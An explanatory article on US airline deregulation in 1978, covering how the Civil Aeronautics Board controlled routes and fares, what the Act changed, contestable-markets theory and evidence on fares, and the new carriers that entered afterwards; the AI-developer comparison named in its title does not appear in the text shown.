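# US airline deregulation of 1978: new carriers, failures, mergers and safety, and what the record suggests about AI developers

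## How Washington controlled airline entry and fares, and what the 1978 Act removed

Between 1978 and 1985, the United States deregulated its airlines by ending federal control over which airlines could fly which domestic routes and what they could charge. The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* set the dates when that control would end and when the agency that exercised it, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), would close. Dozens of new airlines then began flying. Most of them failed or sold out to bigger rivals, and a few large carriers came to dominate the industry.

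The 1978 Act loosened the economic regulation of airlines but not safety regulation. An American airline needs separate economic authority, which is permission to sell air service to the public, and safety authority, which is permission to operate the aircraft. Before 1978, economic authority came from the CAB. Safety authority comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that a carrier's aircraft, staff and procedures meet its safety rules. The CAB originally had a role in both kinds of regulation, but Congress separated them in 1958, as *Aviation Policy Past and Present* recounts.

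### The certificate

Early American airlines depended on government mail contracts. A 1925 law let private companies bid to carry airmail, and later amendments let the Post Office pay them more than the mail brought in. Carrying passengers was a secondary business. Starting an airline was fairly easy and the subsidies were attractive, so many small carriers appeared. By the 1930s, officials and airline executives worried about "destructive competition", meaning price wars that would leave every carrier too poor to operate well. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2008) cites a 1935 federal report that called it folly to let half a dozen airlines struggle on traffic that could support one good one. The airlines lobbied for regulation and got it in the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938.

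Under that Act, no airline could carry the public between states without a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", a phrase taken from railroad and utility regulation. To issue one, the CAB had to find that the applicant was "fit, willing and able" to provide the service and that the public convenience and necessity required it. Each certificate named the cities at the ends of the route and the stops between them, and the Board could forbid a carrier to skip a stop. An airline also needed the Board's consent to abandon a route. The Board ruled on fares, mergers and agreements between airlines, but it had no power over how many flights a carrier scheduled or what aircraft it used.

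The 16 airlines already flying in 1938 received certificates for their existing routes. They became known as the trunk carriers, or trunks, and included United, American, TWA and Eastern. The CAB admitted no new trunk carrier for the next forty years. Mergers reduced their number to 11 by the late 1970s in Borenstein and Rose's count, and to ten in some others. The counts probably differ on whether to include Pan American, which had a 1938 certificate but could not sell tickets for travel within the continental United States. After the Second World War, the Board licensed a second class of airline, the local service carriers, to connect smaller towns with the trunk network. It kept them mostly off the trunks' routes, and in 1978 they still carried less than a tenth of domestic passenger traffic.

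The CAB is usually said to have turned down 79 consecutive applicants for entry between 1950 and 1974. *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* (1986), a report from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favored deregulation, gives this figure and cites a footnote in a 1985 book by the economists Elizabeth Bailey, David Graham and Daniel Kaplan. The figure is therefore second-hand at best, and it doesn't show how many of the 79 were serious proposals with aircraft and money behind them. It is consistent with other counts, which put refusals at nearly a hundred from 1938 to the mid-1970s. Nobody disputes that the CAB admitted no new trunk airlines. Passenger traffic grew by roughly 14 to 16 percent a year between 1938 and 1977, so lack of demand does not explain their absence.

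An airline applying to fly a route had to prove that its service was "required". John Barnum, who was acting Secretary of Transportation in early 1975, described how this test worked in FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago?* (1998). If a carrier already flew the route, a second one would take some of its passengers, and the Board treated harm to the existing carrier as a sign that the public did not require the newcomer. Almost any competitor worth having would fail this test. Barnum, a lawyer with a background in antitrust, called it a test of injury to a competitor rather than to competition.

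The Board also limited competition by delaying decisions. World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1967 to fly a low-fare scheduled service between New York and Los Angeles. The Board studied the application for six and a half years, then dismissed it because the record had gone "stale". Continental, already a trunk carrier, waited eight years for permission to fly between San Diego and Denver, and got it only when a federal appeals court ordered the Board to grant it. Barnum, who describes both cases, was an advocate looking back after two decades, and these are presumably among the worst he knew. But competition was limited on most major routes. Borenstein and Rose report that of the hundred largest city-pair routes in 1958, 23 were effectively monopolies and another 57 were effectively shared by two airlines.

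The Board could also award a lucrative new route to a carrier in financial trouble and so avoid paying it a subsidy. It could reward an airline for serving unprofitable towns in the same way. This kept the industry stable and the subsidy bill low. But it left airlines with route maps shaped by decades of such decisions, which were not necessarily the cheapest to fly or the most useful to passengers. Airlines could not redraw these maps when jets arrived and travel patterns shifted.

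### Why high fares did not make airlines rich

The CAB controlled fares as tightly as routes. It generally required carriers on the same route to charge the same fare, approved general increases when carriers asked for them, and was suspicious of discounts. An airline with older, slower aircraft could not charge less. From the early 1970s the CAB set fares using a formula based on distance and average industry costs, designed to yield a 12 percent return on investment if airlines filled 55 percent of their seats.

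The airlines did not earn enormous profits, even though they were protected and their fares were fixed at high levels. This was because the Board set fares but could not limit the number of flights.

A hypothetical flight with 100 seats costs $3,000 to operate, however many people are on board. At a fare of $42, the airline needs about 71 passengers to cover its costs. If the Board fixes the fare at $60, the flight breaks even with 50 passengers and makes a profit of $1,200 with 70. A rival cannot offer a $50 ticket, but it can compete for that profit by adding a departure at a more convenient hour. The new flight makes a profit if it attracts more than 50 passengers. Most of them will come from other airlines, because the fare has not fallen and few new people have decided to travel. The other airlines then add flights to win their passengers back, until the average plane carries about 50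 people. At that point the profit is gone and each passenger costs $60 to carry.

The contest got worse because travelers tended to look first to the airline with the most departures. A carrier with more than half of the flights on a route therefore got an even larger share of the passengers, and no airline wanted to be the one that cut back. The Board also made it worse when it raised fares to restore profits, because a higher fare lowered the number of passengers a flight needed to break even. At a $75 fare, the invented flight needs only 40 passengers. Airlines responded by adding flights, which left planes emptier and raised the cost per passenger, and soon there was a case for another fare increase. Economists called this the ratchet effect. Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist who later ran the CAB, had stated the general principle in 1971 that if regulation holds price above cost, competition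 will push cost up to meet the price.

Airlines flew with more empty seats on routes the CAB regulated. Borenstein and Rose report that from 1960 to 1965, airlines flying within California, outside the CAB's reach, filled over 71 percent of their seats. The trunks' load factor, or share of seats sold, was more than 15 percentage points lower on regulated routes. By the early 1970s, average load factors had dropped below 50 percent for the first time under the CAB. Barnum's figures show the trunks back up to 55.4 percent in fiscal 1974 and 53 percent in 1975, though coast-to-coast flights were still in the 40s. Most airline executives insisted that good service required that many empty seats, but the chairman of TWA, who opposed deregulation, privately admitted to Barnum that he could run an acceptable service at 65 percent.

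Airlines competed on comfort too, with better meals, more legroom and newer aircraft. Some removed seats to make room for a piano bar, but the CAB still calculated fares as if those seats were there. To deal with the empty planes, the CAB approved agreements in which the airlines on a route jointly cut the number of seats they offered, which antitrust law would otherwise have forbidden. By 1975 such agreements covered 29 percent of the passenger traffic of the three largest carriers.

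The economist Theodore Keeler estimated in 1972 that regulated fares exceeded long-run competitive costs by 20 percent to nearly 100 percent, with the biggest gaps on long routes. His model predicted actual fares on unregulated routes within single states to within about three percent, which is a decent check on it. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, arrived at a similar range, with regulated fares as much as 50 to 100 percent too high. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed Keeler's assumptions and methods in 1977 and found them generally valid. All of these estimates depend on a model of what an unregulated industry would have looked like, and much of their evidence comes from the same few unregulated airlines.

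### Airlines outside the Board's control

Those airlines existed because federal power over commerce did not, at least in principle, extend to business within a single state. A carrier that flew only within one state and avoided interstate business did not need a CAB certificate, though it still needed the FAA's approval, as all carriers did.

California had the best-known of these intrastate airlines. In 1965 the legal scholar Michael Levine compared two routes of similar length. The lowest fare between Boston and Washington, where only CAB-certificated trunk airlines flew, was $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route 59 miles shorter, and charged $11.43 on the same type of modern turboprop and $13.50 on a jet.

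Los Angeles to San Francisco was the busiest air route in the world, which may have made it cheaper to serve because planes on busy routes are easier to fill. Levine thought the route had become so busy largely because several airlines had competed to keep fares low and flights frequent. A single pair of routes cannot settle which explanation is right. Texas provided a second case after Southwest Airlines began flying between cities there in 1971 and made money, at least in some markets, at half its competitors' fares, but these were also short routes between large cities. The intrastate airlines were good evidence that the CAB's fares were too high on such routes, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a town with two flights a day.

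More than 150 non-scheduled carriers, or "nonskeds", started at the end of the Second World War under an exemption meant for small local businesses that flew an occasional charter. Some used it to run what amounted to regular airline service, and the CAB spent much of the 1950s trying to shut down the worst offenders. From 1964 the survivors could fly only charters, under rules that protected the scheduled airlines. To sell one kind of package tour, for example, they had to include three stops and a two-week stay, and charge at least 110 percent of the published airfare for the whole route. By 1978 about ten were left, including World Airways.

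The nonskeds' record is an unreliable guide to what happened to new airlines after deregulation. The numbers look similar, but the nonskeds were never free to compete. The CAB limited what they could sell and prosecuted them when they sold more, while a scheduled carrier in difficulty could generally count on its help. The nonskeds' failures are some evidence that small airlines are fragile, but it is hard to separate that fragility from the effects of how the CAB treated them.

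A third group of airlines had nearly free entry decades before the Act. In 1952 the CAB gave a blanket exemption to airlines that flew only small aircraft, and in 1972 it raised the limit to 30 passengers. These air taxis, later known as commuter airlines, needed safety certification from the FAA but could then fly wherever they liked. The cargo company Federal Express started under the same exemption. When it outgrew its small jets, it asked to replace two of them with one larger plane on its busiest routes. The Board refused, so Federal Express flew the two small jets together on those routes.

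### From the hearings to the Act

Economists had argued against the CAB since the 1960s with little political effect. That changed in the 1970s, when nearly everybody had a grievance. The fuel crisis of 1973 and 1974 pushed up costs and fares, the airlines lost about $100 million in 1974, and the Board had by then abolished the discount fares that many younger travelers relied on. Congress was also preparing to spend billions on the Penn Central and five other bankrupt railroads. Barnum, who worked on that rescue, blamed much of the collapse on the same style of regulation and recalls that members of Congress did not want a "Penn Central with wings".

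Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the subject in early 1975, with Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, as his counsel. The first volume of the record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of Civil Aeronautics Board practices and procedures* (1975), covers February 6 to March 21. The hearings publicized the low fares in California and Texas and the Board's habit of siding with the airlines. Barnum, the first executive branch witness to speak for deregulation, admits in the FindLaw piece that he and Breyer had worked out both Kennedy's questions and his own answers the night before.

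President Ford's administration drafted a bill that same year. As described in a memorandum in the Ford Library (1975), it was much more cautious than the Act Congress eventually passed. It would have removed the restrictions on existing certificates within five years and allowed limited entry into new markets only after that, with fares free to move within a fixed zone.

The CAB itself came out in favor of deregulation in April 1976 under John Robson, whom President Ford had made chairman in 1975. In 1977 President Carter replaced Robson with Kahn, who moved faster toward deregulation. In an interview for Time's *Flying the Crowded Skies*, Kahn said the Board was making every carrier a potential competitor of every other by helping any airline that wanted to enter a market. The idea that the mere possibility of entry would hold fares down was central to the case for the Act.

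Opponents of a new law argued that Kahn's reforms made it unnecessary, since the Board could open the market by itself. Reformers answered that Robson and Kahn were still bound by a statute and court precedents that made public need the test for every new route. A later chairman could also have reversed their changes. Congress had meanwhile run a trial of sorts with air cargo, which it deregulated for existing cargo carriers in November 1977 and opened to any fit applicant a year later.

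The large airlines mostly opposed the bill. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, so did labor unions, which feared competition from nonunion workers, and safety advocates, who feared that airlines under pressure would cut corners. In 1975, the airlines' trade association had told Kennedy that his proposals would eliminate 272 nonstop trunk routes and 826 subsidized regional ones, and raise the federal subsidy bill from $70 million a year to more than $1 billion. The year before, it had predicted that looser charter rules would be the beginning of the end of the national air system. The CAB loosened them anyway, and United benefited most. The Senate passed the deregulation bill 83 to 9 and the House passed it 363 to 8. Carter signed it on October 24, 1978.

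### How the entry test changed

The Act's most important change was to the test for certifying a domestic service. Before 1978 the CAB could certify a service only if the public convenience and necessity "required" it. Under Section 8 of the Act, a service need only be "consistent with" the public convenience and necessity. A second airline on a route is nearly always consistent with the public's convenience, even though it is seldom required.

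Section 14 then shifted the burden of proof on public convenience from the applicant to whoever opposed the application, usually an airline already on the route. The applicant still had to show that it was fit, willing and able. The Board had to treat the new service as consistent with the public convenience unless most of the evidence pointed the other way, so evenly balanced evidence on that question favored the applicant. The old word "required" still applied to international routes until *Public Law 96-192* (1980) extended the looser test to them.

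The Act also set deadlines for handling applications. Within 90 days of an application, the Board had to dismiss it, set it for a hearing or begin considering it under a simplified procedure, and later steps had deadlines too. The Board could no longer legally delay an application as it had delayed World Airways's.

Two shortcuts avoided the public convenience test almost entirely. The first was for dormant routes. Many airlines held certificates, which other airlines could not easily get, for nonstop services they did not fly. If a carrier failed to fly such a route at least five times a week for 13 weeks out of 26, and no more than one other airline served it, the Board had to give a certificate within 15 days to the first applicant that met the safety requirements and could follow the Board's rules. If two or more airlines were flying the route, the Board had 60 days to decide and could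 refuse, but the presumption favored the applicant.

The other shortcut was the automatic entry program. In each of 1979, 1980 and 1981, an airline could pick one new nonstop route and receive it within 60 days unless the Board found the airline unfit. Each carrier could also close one of its own routes each year to this kind of entry. The program was open only to the larger intrastate carriers and to airlines that had flown under a CAB certificate for the whole of the previous year. It therefore helped Pacific Southwest and Southwest expand and helped the trunks enter one another's routes, but a new airline had to use the ordinary application.

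All of this was temporary, because the Act had an end date for nearly everything the CAB did.

| Date in the Act | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 24, 1978 | The new entry test begins; airlines may cut fares to as much as 50 percent below a standard level |
| January 1979 | The first of three yearly rounds of automatic entry opens |
| July 1, 1979 | Airlines may raise fares to 5 percent above the standard level |
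| December 31, 1981 | The public convenience test ends for domestic passenger routes, and so does the Board's power to name the cities on a certificate |
| January 1, 1983 | Control of domestic fares ends; review of domestic mergers is due to pass to the Justice Department |
| January 1, 1985 | The CAB closes |

The "standard level" for fares was what an airline had charged on July 1, 1977, adjusted at least twice a year for changes in the industry's operating costs. In the zone around that level, Congress left much more room for fares to fall than to rise. A carrier with 70 percent or more of the passengers on a route had no automatic right to raise its fares there. The Board could still block a cut that it judged predatory, meaning one that would violate the antitrust laws. The Board moved faster than the schedule on most of these points.

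The Act also made it easier to leave a route. An airline that wanted to end all its service to a city had to give 90 days' notice. To reassure small towns, Congress guaranteed ten years of basic air service to every city named on an airline's certificate when the Act passed, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*.

Congress expected some airlines to fail. The Act promised monthly payments, for up to six years, to long-serving employees who lost their jobs or pay when a certificated airline went bankrupt or shrank by at least 7.5 percent within a year. The promise covered the first ten years after the Act, and applied only if the CAB decided that deregulation was the main cause.

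### What a new airline still has to prove

The public convenience requirement lapsed at the end of 1981, but the law still required airlines to be "fit, willing and able." The Department of Transportation took over applying this fitness test after the CAB closed.

The Act requires an applicant to be fit, willing and able to perform the service properly and to obey the law and the regulations, but it does not define the three words separately. The Board, and the Department after it, have interpreted the requirement to cover whether the managers know how to run an airline, whether the company has a workable plan and enough money to carry it out, and whether its record suggests that it will follow the rules. Officials applying the test have no reason to consider whether the route already has enough flights or whether the newcomer will hurt an existing carrier.

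Section 20 made fitness a requirement for as long as an airline flies, and the Act directed the Board to modify, suspend or revoke the certificate of any airline that did not remain fit, after notice and a hearing. A carrier must also hold insurance against deaths, injuries and damage. On paper, the fitness requirement allows the government to remove a weak airline before it gets into trouble, but this depends on officials checking the airline's condition after it is first certified.

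The FAA regulates safety separately. A company with honest managers, plenty of money and a finding of fitness still cannot carry passengers until the FAA certifies its operation. Before 1978, an airline could meet all the FAA's requirements and still be kept from flying, or limited to routes within California, because the CAB saw no need for it.

Safety advocates worried about a connection between economic and safety regulation that the statute did not mention. Protected airlines could perhaps afford to do more than the safety rules required, while airlines in a price war might do only the minimum. Looking back from 2008, Borenstein and Rose see little evidence of significant interaction between the two kinds of regulation. Congress had no such evidence either way in 1978. It stated in the Act that deregulation should not reduce the existing standard of safety, and it ordered the Secretary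 of Transportation to report every January on accidents, violations of the safety rules, and how many people the FAA would need to enforce them.

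## The theory of contestable markets

Kahn expected airlines to keep fares down on a route if others could easily enter it. The economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig formalized this kind of reasoning in papers from 1977 onward and a book in 1982.

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defined a contestable market as one that firms can enter freely and leave without cost. Entry is free if a newcomer can produce as cheaply as the incumbent and customers think its product is just as good, even if entering is expensive. Exit is costless if the newcomer can recover everything it spent on entering, apart from ordinary wear on its equipment.

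Such a market is open to "hit-and-run" entry. If a monopolist charges more than its costs, including a normal return on investment, another firm can enter, take its customers by charging slightly less, and leave with the profit once the monopolist cuts its price. The monopolist can prevent this only by charging no more than its costs. It also has to avoid waste, because a more efficient rival could undercut it. A firm could therefore be the only seller in a contestable market for years and still behave as if it had competitors.

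Baumol derived a stronger result for markets with two or more sellers: the price must equal marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. If the price were higher, an entrant could take all of one seller's customers and a few of another's, and make an extra profit on those few. This doesn't work against a monopolist, because there is no second seller to take customers from, and the entrant might have to cut its price sharply to sell more than the monopolist did.

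In a contestable market, the number of firms is a poor guide to how well customers are doing. Baumol argued that where entry costs are negligible, high concentration and a long absence of entry "may be signs of virtue, not of vice". Officials later used similar reasoning to approve airline mergers. Baumol also called perfect contestability a benchmark that real markets rarely, if ever, meet.

*William Baumol and Contestability*, a history of the theory, traces it to Baumol's work with economists at the Bell Telephone Laboratories of AT&T, the telephone monopoly. Baumol advised AT&T for three decades from 1966. The company had an interest in the idea that a monopoly could be harmless, but that does not affect whether the mathematics is right. Some supporters of the 1978 Act relied partly on contestability, according to *Transportation Markets*. But the low fares in California and Texas came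 from airlines that actually competed with each other, so that part of the case for the Act did not need the theory.

### Why airlines seemed to fit

Elizabeth Bailey, an economist who contributed to the theory, was a member of the CAB during deregulation. Bailey and Panzar (1981), in *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation*, started from the fact that many air routes look like natural monopolies, meaning that one firm can serve them more cheaply than two, because large aircraft cost less per seat. On a 1,500-mile flight with three-quarters of the seats filled, a 162-seat Boeing 727 cost $81 per passenger and a 380-seat DC-10 cost $69. In January 1980, trunk and local service carriers served 1,686 nonstop routes, and 1,161 of those routes had only one such carrier.

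Governments usually regulate the prices of natural monopolies such as electric utilities. Bailey and Panzar argued that airlines were different because their main assets, aircraft, can move. An airline that leaves a route can fly the same plane somewhere else the next day. Runways and terminals cannot move, but they mostly belong to cities. Bailey and Panzar concluded that even a monopoly route should have fares near cost, as long as other airlines had suitable aircraft and staff at both airports.

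Between July 1978 and July 1979, the trunk and local service carriers added 449 nonstop services and dropped 332. Of the new services, 270 linked two airports where the airline already operated, 170 had one end at such an airport, and only nine required the airline to open stations at both ends. These figures are good evidence that an established airline could easily add a route, but they don't show that a new company could do the same.

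### A hit-and-run example

Suppose an airline carries 100 passengers a day on a route and charges them $150 each. Each passenger costs $100 to carry, so the airline makes $5,000 a day. A second airline with the same costs starts flying the route, charges $120 and takes all 100 passengers. It makes $20 on each, or $2,000 a day.

If the entrant can start and stop for free, undercutting the incumbent is worthwhile even for one day. The incumbent can prevent this only by charging $100 before anyone enters, as it would in a perfectly contestable market.

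Now suppose that the entrant must first spend $200,000 that it cannot get back, on advertising, training and setting up at the airports. At $2,000 a day, it needs 100 days to recover the money. Even if it undercut the incumbent by only a dollar and made $4,900 a day, it would need 41 days. The incumbent can match the new fare within a day. An entrant that leaves then, after one day at $2,000, has lost $198,000.

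Staying in the market could be worse for the entrant. The cost of $100 per passenger might be that of a $10,000 flight divided among 100 people. If both airlines charge $120 and each gets 50 passengers, each takes in $6,000 and loses $4,000 a day. An entrant that foresees this will stay away, and the incumbent can keep charging $150.

Hit-and-run entry is profitable only if the launch cost is less than the daily profit multiplied by the number of days before the incumbent responds. In this example, the launch cost must be below $2,000. Baumol avoided the problem by assuming that entrants judge a market by the prices they see before they enter. He acknowledged that his outline left out "entrants' fear of responsive pricing".

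An entrant could also avoid the problem by signing up customers at the lower price before it spends anything. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1968 that firms could compete this way for a whole market, even one with room for only one seller. But most airline passengers buy one trip at a time.

### The premises one at a time

The theory assumes that entrants have the same access to technology and customers as incumbents. Any airline could in principle buy the same aircraft, but planes were scarce in 1978 and 1979. Bailey and Panzar also found that few aircraft suited moderately busy routes of 200 to 400 miles, because manufacturers had designed planes either to fit the CAB's 30-seat exemption or to be much larger.

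Airports were a bigger obstacle. Cities often financed terminals by signing long leases with particular airlines, which could then decide whether to let competitors use their gates. When the British low-fare airline Laker looked for space at Kennedy Airport in New York, no airline would give it any, though National Airlines had unused room in its terminal. So Laker sold tickets on Queens Boulevard and took passengers to the airport by bus. At Kennedy and three other crowded airports, the airlines divided the takeoff and landing slots among themselves, and each had a veto.

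An entrant with a plane and a gate still needed passengers to regard its service as equal to an established airline's. Delta and Eastern offered so many connections at Atlanta that no newcomer could match them. Borenstein (1992) warned in *The Evolution of U.S. Airline Competition* that marketing devices such as loyalty programs were giving large airlines with hubs a strategic advantage.

The premise that entry has no unrecoverable cost holds best for aircraft and less well for everything an airline has to do before the first flight. Southwest typically announced its arrival at a new airport about six months ahead so that it could advertise, sell tickets and hire workers (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008, *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*). If a route fails, the airline cannot recover what it spent on advertising. An airline that already has staff and a reputation in both cities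 has much less to lose, which may be why so many of the new services in 1978 and 1979 linked airports that the carrier already used.

The premise that airlines fit worst is that a new carrier can enter a market before the incumbent changes its prices. An entrant needs months to prepare and usually has to announce its plans, while an incumbent can change its fares almost at once. Bailey (1992), in *Airline Deregulation*, cited an estimate of roughly 80,000 fare changes a day. When Northwest cut fares by as much as half in March 1996, United and American matched the cuts (Morrison and Winston 1996). According to *Predatory Incentives and Predation Policy*, incumbents often respond to a new airline by both cutting fares and adding capacity.

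Incumbents did not always respond to entry. The trunk airlines ignored Air Florida when it began flying between the Northeast and Florida, and Bailey and Panzar thought it had too few seats to be worth matching. An airline that small may benefit from being ignored, but it cannot hold down fares for most of the passengers on the route.

### Fares on routes with and without competitors

Under perfect contestability, an airline's fares would not depend on whether a competitor was flying the route. Bailey and Panzar could test this in 1979 because the CAB had set different fare ceilings for different airlines. Trunks could charge up to 5 percent above the standard fare, while local service carriers could charge 30 percent or more above it. If local carriers with a monopoly on a route still kept their fares near the trunks' ceiling, a likely reason was fear that a trunk would enter.

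Local carriers priced around the trunk ceiling, the most that trunk carriers could charge, on 72 percent of their monopoly routes of 401 to 600 miles and on 85 percent of the longer ones. They exceeded it on 75 percent of their monopoly routes of 201 to 400 miles. Daniel Kaplan, an economist at the CAB, compared 43 local carrier routes and found a similar division. When a trunk also flew a route of up to 400 miles, the local carrier's fare was lower by about 16 percent of the standard fare. On longer routes, a trunk's presence made almost no difference.

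Bailey and Panzar concluded that the threat of entry was enough to restrain local carriers' fares on the longer routes. The trunks could have served all of these routes with a tiny fraction of their fleets, whereas short routes needed aircraft that fewer airlines had. This is reasonable evidence that potential competition restrained the local carriers, but weaker evidence that fares were close to cost, because the CAB's formula was already known to set long-distance fares too high. Bailey and Panzar answered that planes were so scarce that a trunk would move one only to a route that earned more than its existing ones. The formula also understated costs on short routes, which could explain some of the higher fares there.

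The trunks' own routes fitted the theory less well. Local carriers lacked the large aircraft needed to threaten entry, and real price competition came mostly from newcomers. World Airways, a former charter company, introduced a low coast-to-coast fare in 1979, and the trunks matched it that summer. When a strike grounded World, fares went back up. Bailey and Panzar accepted that potential competition was not yet a strong force on these routes.

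Later tests were less favorable to the theory. Graham, Kaplan and Sibley (1983) examined fares from late 1980 and early 1981 and rejected the idea that fares did not depend on concentration, the degree to which a few airlines dominated a route. They also largely confirmed that the CAB's rules had led to too many empty seats.

Hurdle, Johnson and colleagues (1989), in *Concentration, Potential Entry, and Performance in the Airline Industry*, studied 867 nonstop city pairs from 1985, after fare controls had ended. They also rejected perfect contestability, but they could best explain fares by counting both the airlines on a route and the potential entrants that economies of scale or scope did not put at a serious disadvantage. An airline with a plane but no connecting passengers at either end of the route might not count.

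A weakness of these comparisons is that high fares attract competitors, so the number of airlines on a route partly depends on the fares it is supposed to explain. A better test would follow the same route over time and find a moment when the threat of entry had risen but no new airline had yet entered.

### When Southwest came to the second airport

Goolsbee and Syverson found such moments in the growth of Southwest Airlines. Southwest might already fly from Cleveland, for example, and then begin service at Washington's Dulles airport without flying between the two. Once it operated at both ends of a route, its chance of starting to fly that route was 18.5 percent per quarter, about 70 times higher than when it operated at only one end.

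They followed seven major airlines from 1993 to 2004 on 704 routes that Southwest threatened in this way. By the time Southwest arrived at the second airport, the incumbents' average fares were 17 percent lower than they had been two to three years earlier, after allowing for wider changes in each airline's fares. Fares had started to fall about nine months before Southwest arrived, probably because its plans were already public. After Southwest began flying the route, the reduction eventually reached 29 percent, so more than half of it came before the new flights began.

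The 17 percent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly 4 to 28 percent. Falling costs at the airports could have produced the same pattern, so Goolsbee and Syverson also compared the threatened routes with the same airlines' other routes from those airports. The estimated fall in fares was still 15 percent. They found no comparable cuts on routes to neighboring airports that Southwest did not serve.

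It is less clear why the incumbents cut fares before Southwest entered. They might have hoped to keep it out, or to win their customers' loyalty before it arrived. On 223 other routes, Southwest began flying as soon as it reached the second airport, so the incumbents had little hope of deterring it. Fares on those routes did not fall significantly in advance, which suggests that the early cuts elsewhere were meant to deter Southwest, but the data were too limited to establish a difference between the two groups of routes.

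These results support the idea that the threat of entry alone can lower fares, but they count against perfect contestability. If fares had already been at cost, incumbents would have had little room to cut them when Southwest threatened to enter, and its actual entry would not have lowered them further. Southwest also had unusually low costs, so its effect may overstate what an ordinary potential entrant can do. Gayle and Wu (2013) extended the method to account for how fares and entry influence each other, and found that incumbents seemed most threatened by airlines that had a hub at one end of the route and were not their allies.

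### What the theory's authors conceded

A weaker form of the theory fits this evidence. Potential competitors can hold down fares on a route if they already operate at its airports and have suitable aircraft, but usually by less than a competitor already flying the route. The theory's argument against legal barriers also holds, since an airline can't put pressure on fares in a market the government bars it from entering.

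Baumol had never claimed that airlines were perfectly contestable. In *Contestability*, Baumol and Willig (1986) reviewed how governments had used the theory and wrote that it had properly justified deregulation "in some special situations". In other situations, they saw it as a source of tools for regulating firms with market power.

In her 1992 article, Bailey accepted that passengers paid somewhat higher fares at airports where one carrier dominated, and she reported the common belief that such dominance gave the carrier some local market power. She still thought competition had grown overall. Under regulation, 70 percent of passengers had flown on routes where a single airline carried at least half the traffic, and by 1992 fewer than 50 percent did.

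She also cited newer economic research on industries where firms can change prices freely but have to pay to change their operations. In such industries, the number of firms tends to shrink and those with the widest range of services tend to dominate. Hit-and-run entry requires nearly the opposite conditions, because the entrant must be able to change its operations before its rivals change their prices.

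## The new carriers: who entered and why they could

After 1978, an established airline could try a new route with planes and staff it already had, but a new company had to find planes, crews, gates and money before it could carry a passenger. Dozens of companies did this within six years of the Act.

When the Act passed, 23 airlines had CAB authority to fly scheduled passenger jets: 11 trunk carriers, eight local service carriers, and two airlines each in Alaska and Hawaii. Borenstein and Rose count 47 new entrants by 1984. Entry peaked again between 1993 and 1995, when 18 independent airlines started. Of the airlines that had entered by 1984, only Southwest still flies as a separate company. Frontier, which started in Denver in 1994, is the only one left from the 1990s wave.

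Other counts differ widely. In 2004, The Economist put the number of newcomers since deregulation at 34. Jordan, in *Airline Entry Following U.S. Deregulation* (2005), listed 129 airlines that began scheduled interstate jet service between 1979 and 2003. He worked from the traffic and financial reports that airlines must file, so he may have missed a few that failed before filing any. His list is long partly because it includes affiliates of larger carriers and companies that had already flown cargo, charters, commuter routes or routes within one state. It is a good guide to how many airlines started jet service, but it overstates how many new, independent companies competed with the established carriers.

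### Newcomers since 2000

Peterson (2018) noted in *Impacts of Airline Deregulation* that few airlines had started even during the profitable years after the 2008 financial crisis. Peterson, a former Boeing analyst, thought the big airlines had become rich enough after their mergers to compete extremely hard against any newcomer.

JetBlue began flying from Kennedy Airport in 2000, with new Airbus jets and about $130 million from investors. Betz (2026), in *JetBlue creditors hire advisors as financial concerns grow*, reported in October that the airline had $8.5 billion in debt and lease obligations and that its bond prices had plunged. Its finance chief has told staff that the airline is not considering filing for bankruptcy, according to ch-aviation's *US's JetBlue reiterates*.

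Virgin America started in 2007, after a dispute over who controlled it. Foreigners may hold at most 25 percent of the voting shares in an American airline, and Borenstein and Rose cite the case to illustrate how aggressively the government enforces this limit. Alaska Airlines bought Virgin America in 2016 and later retired the name.

Avelo and Breeze began flying in the spring of 2021. Avelo was still operating at the start of 2026. Breeze is expanding and announced 22 more routes in October 2026 (Vasile, 2026, *Breeze Adds Four New Destinations, 22 Routes*).

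Takeoff and landing slots at the most crowded airports have become expensive. After the low-fare airline Spirit closed, JetBlue won 22 of Spirit's slots at New York's LaGuardia Airport with a bid of $58.5 million, or about $2.7 million per slot. Frontier bid $1 million less. Cranky Flier's *Cranky Weekly Review presented by Oakland San Francisco Bay Airport* (2026) reports that Breeze and Frontier have asked the government to reserve any future slots for low-cost airlines.

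### Which airlines count as new

Some studies count World Airways, Southwest and People Express as new entrants, though the three had little in common in 1978. World had flown charters since the late 1940s and had large jets and experienced crews, but no scheduled network. Southwest had run a scheduled airline in Texas for seven years, and People Express did not yet exist.

*Airline Safety After Deregulation* (Oster, 2012) separates former charter and intrastate airlines from completely new ones. Borenstein and Rose evidently count them together, because they name Southwest, a former intrastate airline, as one of only two survivors among the airlines that had entered by 1984. The other was America West, which started in 1983. A study limited to companies founded after the Act would count only America West and leave out Southwest, the most successful low-fare airline in the country.

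Mergers make it harder to classify airlines as new entrants or legacy carriers. America West bought US Airways, a former local service carrier, in 2005 and took its name. Borenstein and Rose list the combined company as both a surviving new entrant and a surviving legacy carrier, and either label is defensible.

Which airlines count as new also affects accident statistics, because a single crash can dominate the record of a small group. Air Florida, which had a fatal crash in 1982, was new to interstate service but had flown within Florida for years before the Act.

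### Why new airlines had lower costs

Airlines usually compare their costs per available seat-mile, which is one seat, occupied or empty, flown one mile. In the mid-1980s, People Express spent about 5 cents per seat-mile, while the large established airlines spent about 8. Borenstein and Rose compared the legacy carriers with 11 low-cost airlines between 1984 and 2011 and described the low-cost airlines' advantage as enormous. If anything, their comparison understates the advantage, because most of the low-cost airlines flew shorter flights than the industry average, and short flights cost more per mile than long ones.

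Wages explain part of the gap. According to Peterson, from the early 1960s the CAB let airlines raise fares as wages rose, so managers had little reason to bargain hard with unions. Pilots did especially well because their contracts gave them much of the benefit when airlines bought larger and faster planes. A new airline could hire people at the bottom of the pay scale, often without a union. American responded in 1983 by putting its new hires on a lower scale.

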